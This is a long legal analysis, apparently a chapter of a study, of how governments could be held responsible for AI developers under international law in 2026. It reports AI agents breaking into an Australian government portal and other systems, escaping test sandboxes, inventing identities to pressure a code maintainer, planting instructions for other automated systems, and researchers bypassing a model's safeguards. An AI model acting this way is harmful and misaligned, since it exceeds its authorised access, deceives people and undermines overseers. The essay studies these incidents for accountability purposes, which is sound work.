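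President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists as signatories nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies, and the difference may reflect late signatures.

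The text uses stronger verbs for some points than for others. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The coverage of internal use goes further than the EU Act, which barely covers it. But developers only "acknowledge" the risk that someone will remove a model's safeguards, and only "recognize" the importance of monitoring for new capabilities. They support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

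Governments promised even less about liability. They recognised the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, partly "to provide AI companies with legal certainty". They did not agree to pay for it or to make companies pay.

All the signatories commit "to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. In a treaty, this wording would impose a duty of effort like the one on states that sponsor seabed miners. Here it is a political promise, and it requires nothing in a country whose authorities have set or recognised none.

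OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call. The United States took part in the discussions through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent but did not sign. Google, Meta and China did not sign either. If OpenAI ignored its promise to build shutdown mechanisms, the US government would not have broken a promise of its own. Canada and France, by contrast, signed alongside developers based in their own countries, Cohere and Mistral.

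Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. He is probably right about compliance, but the document may still serve as evidence in a later dispute over whether a government was diligent.

### Agreements between governments

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November concerns who gets AI technology. The United States signed it with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed to work together against the theft or smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They also plan five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy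 frameworks" (JNS's *US, Israel among 10 countries to sign economic security declaration*). News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that the American official in charge expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later.

The declaration resembles the early suppliers' groups for nuclear goods, in which a few countries coordinated their own export rules and outsiders complained. China's foreign ministry said it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings". A developer would undermine the declaration's purpose by letting smugglers obtain its technology, but not by building an unsafe model and keeping it well guarded.

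At a summit in September, the United States and China separately agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another high-level exchange by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). In mid-November VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operating and that the two sides relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials.

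Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported a broader statement by Xi that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

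A spoken promise can bind a state. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance that its foreign minister had given Denmark about Greenland. But that assurance was clear, and both sides agreed on what the minister had said. Bessent's version does not define a major operation or human involvement, and Xinhua's expresses only an aim. Even if the understanding binds both governments, it covers their armed forces, not private developers.

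Wider talks on autonomous weapons have produced no limits either. A UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years working on a possible accord. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, but the effort fell short, and activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

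### Existing weapons law

The older treaties already bind governments in one area of AI risk. Suppose a company's model gives a customer working instructions for a nerve agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the company's home state to prohibit private persons from helping to make chemical weapons. If the company knew what the customer was doing, its position would be much like that of Imhausen, which supplied drawings for Rabta. If it did not know, it has probably committed no offence, and the state has not breached this duty just because its law did not cover the company's conduct.

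The Biological Weapons Convention offers a better argument, because it requires states to take "any necessary measures" to prevent the making of biological weapons on their territory. Another state could argue that these measures now include basic safeguards on AI models. No court has considered this, and a government could answer that the same information is in libraries. That answer becomes less convincing as models give more practical help than a library can.

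Resolution 1540 requires export controls on technology, but defines that technology by reference to existing treaties and control lists. Those lists cover technical know-how for making particular weapons and equipment, and generally exempt information that is already public. An AI model that could derive such know-how is not clearly either controlled know-how or public information.

### The argument for an existing duty

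Druzin and colleagues argue that governments do not have to wait for a new treaty. Under the precautionary principle, states may not wait for scientific certainty before acting to prevent serious or irreversible harm. Druzin and colleagues consider this a general principle of international law, which binds even states that have not accepted it in a treaty. The exact probability that AI will cause human extinction is unknown, but experts generally accept that it is above zero, and extinction is irreversible. Druzin and colleagues therefore conclude that governments must act despite the uncertainty.

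One argument for holding governments responsible for AI developers rests on the right to life in human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, requires governments to protect life as well as refrain from killing. The UN committee that monitors the treaty has said that governments must take reasonable measures against reasonably foreseeable threats from private persons and companies. If an uncontrolled AI system is such a threat, a government that leaves developers unregulated fails in this duty, even if the company's conduct is not attributable to the state.

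Another argument relies on states' duty to prevent significant harm to other countries, which judges have developed mainly in environmental cases. This argument is easier to prove than the one Druzin and colleagues make, because it does not depend on a risk of extinction and can rest on familiar kinds of harm, such as a model disabling hospitals or power stations abroad.

Governments would also struggle to argue that they could not control the training of frontier models, which requires large data centres that few companies own. A developer that rents computing power leaves a record with the cloud provider. The country where the data centre is located can require the provider to identify its customers, report very large jobs or cut a customer off. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including through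 rented computing power in data centres abroad. A government that can restrict rented computing power to protect its technological lead can also restrict it for safety.

A provider of computing power can usually see how much a customer uses, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. If the data centre is outside the developer's home state, each of the two states could say that the other was better placed to act.

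### Objections to the argument

The argument from precaution is open to challenge because the principle's legal contours remain debated, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. Many governments accept the principle only where a treaty contains it. In *Pulp Mills* the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach might help interpret the river treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof, so Argentina still had to prove its case. The harm prevention argument has a similar weakness, because a defendant could argue that the climate ruling concerned customary environmental law and that an AI model is not pollution.

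The right to life has a firmer basis in treaty law, but the two countries that matter most have limited what they accept. The United States joined the covenant in 1992 but has long denied that it applies outside American territory. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. An American could still invoke the duty to protect life over a danger at home, including a threat to all humanity. The argument would be much weaker for people abroad harmed by an American company's model.

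Whether the danger is foreseeable depends on which danger the accuser alleges. On extinction, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. The answers don't show how likely the researchers thought this was. Experts also disagree about the evidence, and a court would hesitate to choose between them.

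The White House accord calls for companies to stop their models from hacking. The Paris Call lists loss of control as a risk, along with misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Governments that signed these documents cannot easily claim later that nobody could have foreseen such harm.

The lack of an agreed threshold is a more serious problem. Centrifuge suppliers had a list of parts, and inspectors could count them. According to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, governments disagree even about what makes AI dangerous, and richer and poorer countries are particularly divided. Without a threshold, a judge could not rule that a government should have stopped a particular training run, but could still find against a government that had no law on dangerous models, no means of investigating them and no plan for an emergency.

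Timing also gives an accuser reason to argue for a duty to regulate. Under the International Law Commission's Articles, a state would breach a duty to prevent human extinction only once extinction had occurred, when nobody would be left to bring a claim. Druzin and colleagues avoid this problem by arguing for a duty to regulate, which a state can breach while there is still time to demand that it comply. But their claim then depends on the point governments are most likely to contest, since none has expressly accepted a general duty to regulate AI to prevent extinction.

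## AI agents that crossed borders in 2026

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI copied non-public files from an Australian government website. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. OpenAI had asked this one to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency, then turned to a portal that publishes figures on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents a minister tabled in parliament, the agent got the portal's server to run its instructions without a password. It read program files and settings, and created a small test file on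 the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, deleted anything or kept its access.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. The company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September. It is not clear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

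### Whom Australia held to account

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 24 September. He had already called Altman to express "extreme concern", and told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government, Common Dreams (2026) reported. He set up a taskforce to find out whether the breach had broken any laws and where existing laws fell short. OpenAI apologised and announced its own Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

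In October OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) gives the fullest account of his evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that reporting such breaches was voluntary, and said they would welcome a law requiring it.

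On 10 November Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that he planned mandatory reporting and a regulator able to impose significant penalties. The review also proposed considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by AI. The review's findings remain unpublished, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest of other outlets' reports, says that the agent broke no current law. It adds that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which is an odd reason given that the victim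 was the government.

All of this concerned the company, and Australia appears to have made no public claim that the United States was responsible, though diplomats may have raised the matter privately. In late November the foreign minister, Penny Wong, gave a 35-minute speech on foreign policy. Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* discusses AI at length in its account of the speech but mentions no complaint against Washington. Australia came closest to a public demand on other governments on 21 September, when it joined more than 20 countries in calling for control of frontier models. Their call concerned future standards, and they did not accuse anyone of a breach.

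Australia had practical reasons to deal with OpenAI directly. The company is helping to build a large data centre near Sydney (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026), so Australian regulators will have some leverage over it. A claim against the United States would have meant accusing an ally of breaking international law over a set of health statistics.

### Whether the United States broke an obligation

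Such a claim would have to start with a rule that the United States was obliged to follow in its dealings with Australia, most obviously respect for sovereignty. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, an analysis written before the incidents, explains that states may not use AI agents to undermine another state's sovereignty or to interfere coercively in its affairs. Its examples are physical harm and interference in democratic processes, and copying spending figures is neither. Most international lawyers do not regard spying as unlawful in itself, and governments routinely copy one another's files. So even if an American intelligence agency had run the agent, Australia would have struggled to name a rule that the United States had broken. The test file helps Australia a little, because the agent changed something on the server, but the portal kept working.

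Australia could instead accuse the United States of failing to restrain OpenAI. According to Just Security, international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory, and this duty extends to harm an agent causes by malfunctioning. The United States does not accept that due diligence in cyberspace is binding. The *Tallinn Manual* does, but limits the duty to operations with serious adverse consequences for the other state.

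The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime binds both countries and comes closest to covering the facts. Each party must make it a crime to enter a computer system intentionally and without right. Each must also be able to hold a company liable if poor supervision allows someone under its authority to commit the offence for the company's benefit. But the offence requires a person who meant to break in, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant to. The United States has had a computer crime statute since the 1980s, but according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, it also fits poorly with a system that acted without intent.

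The United States has therefore probably done what the convention requires, and the gap is in the convention. West Germany's export rules had a similar weakness before August 1984. The failure-to-prevent offence that Australia is considering would close the gap in Australian law but would not oblige the United States to adopt a similar offence.

### Whether the intrusion was an American act

The answer is clearer under the attribution rules. OpenAI is a private company, researching medical spending is not an exercise of public powers, and there is no sign of official instructions. Cory Alpert, a former Biden White House official, wrote in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that there was no suggestion that Washington or OpenAI had ordered the intrusion. The American government was itself a victim. FBC News reported that autonomous agents had also got into sites of the Commerce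 Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

An accuser would have to prove both that Washington directed OpenAI and that OpenAI's agent did what the direction required. A weapons supplier's staff decide to send the goods, whereas OpenAI's staff set a task and say they did not intend the way the agent got around the obstacles. The second point would matter less if the first were true, because a government that ordered a company to use an agent for a break-in could hardly object that the agent chose its own method.

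Alpert points out that if the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese company, Australia would have assumed a deliberate political act. That assumption would have been understandable, but under the attribution rules a company's nationality is no stronger evidence of state responsibility for Russia or China than for the United States. Countermeasures against a home state that was not responsible would themselves breach international law. Australia had weeks to find out what had happened, but Alpert notes that leaders in a more acute crisis might have minutes.

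### What Washington knew in June

Even if the act was not American, the United States may have done too little to prevent it, which depends partly on what it knew. OpenAI says it learned of the Medicare breach only in August, so the American government can hardly have known about it in June. OpenAI's models had already tried to break into a digital library at the University of New Mexico and a public data site in May, and had hacked an online coding service called RubyGems earlier in the year. These incidents became public only later, and Common Dreams reported that the RubyGems case came out in September.

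Australia could still argue that the general risk was foreseeable. In *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who spent decades in US national security, said that specialists had anticipated this kind of event. He cited the UK AI Security Institute's tests of how models behave when they act autonomously. But he had expected a criminal group to cause it, and he was speaking in July, after it had happened.

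How far this helps Australia depends on which version of the duty applies. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* group thought a state need only end operations that it knows about. On that view, the United States had nothing to stop, because the Medicare intrusion was over before anyone in Washington could have heard of it. Nguyen's evidence would be relevant if the United States had to regulate in advance, as courts require for pollution, but a judge might hesitate to call a government careless for not regulating against something with no public precedent.

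### After the July disclosures

On 16 July Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. A few days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability and, for the tests, had made them less likely to refuse such work. The FBI learned of the breach, according to the Mondaq commentary. Anthropic then disclosed a similar failure. An outside testing partner had left a supposedly isolated environment connected to the internet while three Anthropic models were doing hacking exercises, and one model got into the real systems of three organisations. Two of the organisations learned of it only when Anthropic called.

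Hugging Face is American, so its case gave no foreign government an obvious claim. The case matters for state responsibility because it is evidence of what the American government knew. Just Security had warned that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harms and not for the "perhaps unpredictable" actions of agents. By the end of July, the American government knew that agents from two leading developers had escaped from tests and entered other people's computers, and that the victims might not notice. It would be very hard to call the next such breach unpredictable.

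The disclosures do not change the answer for 18 June, because a court judges diligence by what a government knew or should have known at the time. They do affect what the United States could reasonably have done afterwards, such as ordering developers to search their old records and warn foreign victims. OpenAI ran its search without a known order, but a rule would have brought the warning sooner. Walayat Hussain, of the Australian Catholic University, told The Straits Times that firms should have to notify the government within 72 hours when their models enter its systems without permission. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August at the latest, so under such a rule the Australian government would have known by 15 August, 26 days before the email arrived.

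Australia would have had trouble arguing that the United States was careless not to have a notice rule, since Australia had none either. Its position will be stronger if parliament passes the law that Albanese plans to introduce in 2027, because a government that imposes a duty on companies at home can more easily argue that a careful home state would do the same.

The New South Wales incident may be a better test than Medicare. An OpenAI agent got into a research database of the state's crime statistics office, according to the state premier, Chris Minns. Kwon credited the 48-hour warning to the new monitoring, which suggests but does not prove that the access came after the July disclosures. If it did, the United States could not claim that it was unaware of the risk. It could cite the White House accord, but that dates from the end of September and nobody can enforce it. In its climate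 opinion, the International Court of Justice did not accept measures that a state adopts as a formality. The United States would also find it hard to argue that it lacked the means to act, because, according to Hendrix, the government had recently used export control directives to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

Even then, Australia would need to show that a binding duty existed, and that the breach was serious enough to engage it.

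### How much the small harm matters

The Medicare breach did little harm. Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said the government had since made it public, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. Albanese said there was no evidence of harm but still considered the breach serious.

The lack of harm does not by itself defeat a claim, but it matters because the rules that Australia would have to use set thresholds for harm. The *Tallinn Manual* duty requires serious adverse consequences. Spending statistics that the government later published do not meet that threshold, so a claim under the duty would fail even if the United States accepted it.

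If the same server had processed patients' claims and the agent had disabled it for a week, Australia would have had a much stronger case, because many lawyers who see no breach in copying files accept that shutting down another state's public services can violate its sovereignty. Yet American conduct would have been the same, since OpenAI would have run the same test under the same laws and only the server the agent happened to reach would have differed. This is a good reason to judge a home state by the risk it allowed, as courts do with dangerous industries, rather than by the damage that followed. So far, governments have accepted that approach for pollution but not for software.

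The small scale of the harm also limits what Australia could recover. The government closed the portal, moved its data to more secure systems and paid for a forensic investigation. It could claim those costs, as Canada claimed for the search after *Cosmos 954*, but it would have to prove that better American regulation would have prevented the breach. Guarantees against repetition would be worth more to Australia than compensation.

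### When a government runs the agents

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, also had an incident that summer. According to the Mondaq commentary, the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test sessions, all from ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so containment had not failed. In the most serious case, an agent wrote harmful code for a genuine project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also tried to plant instructions for other automated systems to find and carry out.

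Attribution is much easier here than in the Medicare case. The institute belongs to a government department, so its acts are acts of the United Kingdom, even though American companies built the models. Britain could not avoid this by saying that the agents went beyond their instructions. A state answers for officials who exceed their authority, and it would be strange to give it a better excuse for a program than for a person. The simpler view is that the agents were the institute's equipment and the relevant conduct was its officials' decision to run them on the live internet. Knowledge is also fairly easy to show, since testing for such behaviour was the institute's job.

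Identifying a breached rule is still difficult. The known target was a private project, and deceiving a volunteer programmer does not coerce any state. The British government has said since 2018 that it recognises no rule on sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the ban on coercive intervention, so by its own reading it probably broke no rule. France, by contrast, regards a cyberattack on French systems by an organ of a foreign state as a breach of its sovereignty. If the code had gone into software on French servers, France could have made a claim that Britain would have rejected in principle. An attempt to insert the code is a weaker basis for such a claim than a successful insertion would be.

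If the British institute's agents had broken into the Medicare portal, Australia would not have had to prove that a government directed the break-in or should have known of the risk. It would still have had to identify a rule that forbids one state from copying another's health statistics.

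## How home governments protect their AI companies

A country that fines a foreign AI developer, as Australia wants to be able to do, may end up in a dispute with the developer's home government. President Trump set out the American position in February 2025 in a memorandum to his finance and trade officials, the White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025). According to the House Republican Policy Committee's summary, *Defending American Companies and Innovators from Overseas Extortion*, his policy is to use tariffs and other measures against governments that impose discriminatory or disproportionate fines, penalties, taxes or other burdens. That is broad enough to cover a fine for breaking an AI safety rule.

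### American threats over European fines

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. The News International's *Trump orders EU trade probe over $1B Google fine* (2026) reports that €460 million was for favouring Google's own shopping, hotel and flight services in search results, and €430 million was for restricting app developers in its Play Store. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports that Trump accused the EU the next day of "robbing" American companies. He promised an immediate investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government respond to unfair foreign trade practices with tariffs.

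Four months later the investigation had probably not begun, since a Townhall column, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging Trump to open it formally. The US Trade Representative did propose a tariff of up to 15 percent on the EU in November, but based it on a finding that the EU and 13 other economies have too much manufacturing capacity, according to *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations* (2026), a note by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney.

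Other threats concerned taxes and market access. In June, a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on any country that imposed a digital services tax on American technology firms (Stan 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). On 19 October Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, told the Financial Times that European companies could face "devastating" retaliation if Brussels restricted their American rivals. In late November the State Department objected to a proposed EU-wide levy on large digital companies. Головне в Україні's *Що нам втрачати?*, a Ukrainian summary of a Politico report, adds that Washington was preparing more investigations, including one into possible discrimination against American technology firms.

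In September, the United States also announced that it would join Elon Musk's court challenge to a €120 million fine on his platform X for breaking EU transparency rules (Dourou, 2026, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). This is a more orderly way to object than a tariff because EU judges will decide whether the fine was lawful.

Puzder mainly complained that Brussels might be trying to "generate revenue from American companies", as Evans reported for The Epoch Times. Benjamin Haddad, France's Europe minister, had made this easier to believe in September by calling €4.6 billion from Google fines a new source of revenue that should lower member states' payments to the EU budget. European regulators reply that they apply the Digital Markets Act equally to every company it covers, including the Dutch travel site Booking.com and China's ByteDance. Most of these companies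 are American because most of the largest platforms are, so the American majority is weak evidence of discrimination, but American firms still bear most of the cost.

None of these disputes concerned an AI safety rule. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026 and does not appear to have fined one since, so Washington has had no AI safety penalty to retaliate against. Its threats may still have an effect that is hard to see, because a regulator that is deterred never issues the fine. Miller makes a similar argument about nuclear sanctions. The threats have not obviously deterred Europe's competition officials, who fined Google 17 months after the memorandum. The Commission might be more cautious in enforcing a new law, but Washington's complaint of discrimination would be weaker, because the AI Act applies to a French developer such as Mistral on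 the same terms.

A tariff imposed in response to a fine would be hard to justify as a countermeasure, because fining a company for its conduct in the European market does not wrong the United States unless the EU has broken an obligation, such as a trade rule against discrimination. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed to let its panels decide such questions instead of judging for themselves. In 1999 a panel accepted Section 301 only because the American government had promised to use it within those limits. If Trump raised tariffs above the agreed rates without a ruling, the United States would probably be in breach. The EU would have trouble enforcing a judgment, however, because the United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019.

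### American objections at the United Nations

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He appealed to the independence and sovereignty of nations.

Such statements can have legal effects because customary law depends on what states do and accept as binding. A state that objects openly and consistently while a customary rule is forming may not be bound by it, so the American position would help the United States resist a new customary duty specific to AI. But Kratsios objected to control by international bodies, whereas a duty to stop companies from harming other countries leaves control with each national government. An accusing state could therefore agree with him and still bring a claim.

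### China's replies about its AI companies

In early 2025 several governments, including those of Italy, South Korea and Australia, restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot, mainly because of worries about users' data. China's foreign ministry replied that it had never asked any company to collect or store data illegally and never would. It also accused other countries of stretching the idea of national security for political ends.

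American developers accuse Chinese companies of copying their models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers in February 2026. When the White House took up the complaint that April, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies and said that China attached great importance to intellectual property.

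These answers differ from the rogue-company defence that China used over the ring magnets. Over DeepSeek, officials treated the complaints as attacks on Chinese industry. They did not plead ignorance, offer to investigate, or repeat the promise to punish lawbreakers that the foreign ministry had made over Li Fangwei in 2014. In the 2025 statement on data, however, China denied that the government asked companies to act illegally. This denial is legally useful because it gives China an answer to any argument that it instructed the companies and so made their conduct its own.

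Beijing also has less to deny than it did over the magnets, because no arms control treaty forbids a company to train its model on another model's answers. The rule broken is usually in a developer's terms of service. A flat denial does not prove guilt either, as the search of the *Yinhe* showed. China's replies would matter more if an agent from a Chinese developer broke into a foreign hospital's computers. If the ministry then called the report groundless without examining it, the victim could cite that reply as evidence that China had failed to act on a warning.

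### Governments as investors

Some governments protect a developer by buying part of it. Global News reported that Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before its November 2026 budget. Prime Minister Mark Carney said Canada would not wait for people it did not know or trust to decide the future of AI somewhere else. France's public investment bank holds shares in Mistral. Foreign state-backed funds can also invest in developers, as MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi, has done with OpenAI.

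Canada's shares make Cohere's conduct attributable to Canada only if the government uses them to direct that conduct. The shares matter more to whether Canada has exercised due diligence. A large shareholder can often ask for information that a regulator would need a statute to obtain, so a government that invested $1.6 billion and never asked about safety tests would have trouble pleading ignorance. Still, a government may not know what a company it owns is doing, as state-owned Salzgitter's work on Rabta suggests.

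State investment also creates a conflict of interest. A Canadian regulator that fined Cohere would reduce the value of the public's shares, and foreign governments might doubt a Canadian finding that cleared the company. Abu Dhabi also has a financial interest in OpenAI, but it has no regulatory power over the company's work in the United States.

### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the United States showed that it could restrict a developer at short notice. On 9 June Anthropic had released one model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group working on computer defence. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June the company received a government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government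 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it would have to disable both versions for every customer because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The order's legal basis was export control. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as a "deemed export", so the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign-national employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

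The Commerce Department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and that the letter gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

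On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Lutnick lifted the export controls on Anthropic on 30 June. In return, DW reported, the company agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls (Baran 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

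After this, the United States could hardly claim that it was unable to control its developers. An order from one department had shut down, within hours, a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, so the government had to force the withdrawal, and it was able to. The government also acted on a reported weakness that, by Anthropic's account, had harmed nobody. If the next danger threatened mainly foreigners, American officials could not easily say that they had to wait for conclusive evidence.

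Anthropic's promises also affect what the government knows. An official who has tested a model before release and receives reports of its misuse will struggle to call a later incident unforeseeable. If the government approves the release or chooses the customers, that decision is the government's own act, like a licence for centrifuge rotors, and a victim could challenge it directly.

But export controls determine who receives a technology, and a developer can cause harm abroad without exporting anything. OpenAI's agent got into Australia's Medicare portal on 18 June, six days after the order to Anthropic. The same order to OpenAI would not have stopped an American employee from running that task in the United States. The American government might answer that it lacks comparable power over a company's internal tests, but the *Alabama* arbitrators rejected that kind of excuse, and Anthropic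 had called for a statutory process to block unsafe deployments.

The order also does not make a developer's conduct attributable to the United States. Deciding who may use a model is different from directing what it does, so it falls short of effective control. The order helps a claim that the United States failed to prevent harm, but adds very little to a claim that it caused the harm.

Trump's later threats would increase American control. UA.News' *Trump threatened to impose massive fines on companies that build data centers* reports that in November he promised "huge fines" for companies that built data centres abroad, saying that China would otherwise take them all. Puzder had also cited the race with China when he asked Europe to regulate less. If fear of China keeps the data centres in the United States, Washington will find it harder to argue that another country was better placed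 to stop a dangerous training run.

### Nvidia and chip exports

Rivalry with China does not guarantee strict enforcement. Jensen Huang stopped being chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in November 2026, after press reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed. American investigators are examining whether Megaspeed helped move Nvidia's most powerful technology to China in breach of US rules, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia's AI boom faces uncertainty amid CEO scandal and earnings test*. CNBC-TV18's *Nvidia Rout Deepens as China Chip Allegations Put Jensen Huang Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites reports of at least $7.5 billion in chip shipments to China. Nobody has proved the related allegations of spying, which China's foreign ministry called "groundless".

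Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring widespread reports about Megaspeed. Trump said he "would not mind" seeing Huang back at Nvidia. The Washington Post estimated from Trump's disclosures that he held between $13 million and $62 million of the company's shares in late August.

No treaty restricts the sale of these chips to China, so a proven diversion would break American law but no international limit. If such a limit existed, Bessent's accusation would be valuable evidence, because he said publicly that another cabinet member's department had disregarded warnings about a particular company. In the Belgian isopropanol case, nobody outside the customs service could show what officials had seen.

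### When defending a firm becomes adopting its conduct

Governments have long been entitled to defend their companies abroad. In the *Mavrommatis* case of 1924, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state taking up the case of one of its nationals asserts its own right to have international law respected in that person's treatment. The state does not become responsible for what the national did. When Trump describes the EU's fine on Google as robbery, he accuses the EU but does not make the United States responsible for Google's conduct.

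Suppose a developer's agent enters a foreign hospital's network and copies its records. The home government does not adopt the intrusion as its own by denying that it happened or by arguing that the hospital's government has set too high a fine. It very likely does if, as a matter of policy, it tells the company to keep the agent there, much as Iran prolonged the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran. If its intelligence service only kept a copy of the records, the service would answer for that act, but the state would not necessarily have adopted the break-in.

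A government can also shield a company without adopting the company's conduct as its own, as Switzerland did when it destroyed the Tinner files and as an American president could by refusing a chemical weapons inspection. It might withhold a developer's logs from foreign investigators, or threaten tariffs until the victim drops its penalty. The government would be responsible for these acts itself, and an accuser could cite them as evidence that it had failed to investigate. A tariff threat also shows that the government knows what the victim alleges, so it could still dispute the allegation but not claim to be unaware of it.

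## Ways to make governments answer for AI developers

No treaty yet caps the training of AI models, so governments negotiating one can still choose who is responsible when a company breaks it. Treaties on spacecraft, chemicals and seabed mining assign that responsibility in different ways, and researchers have proposed others for AI.

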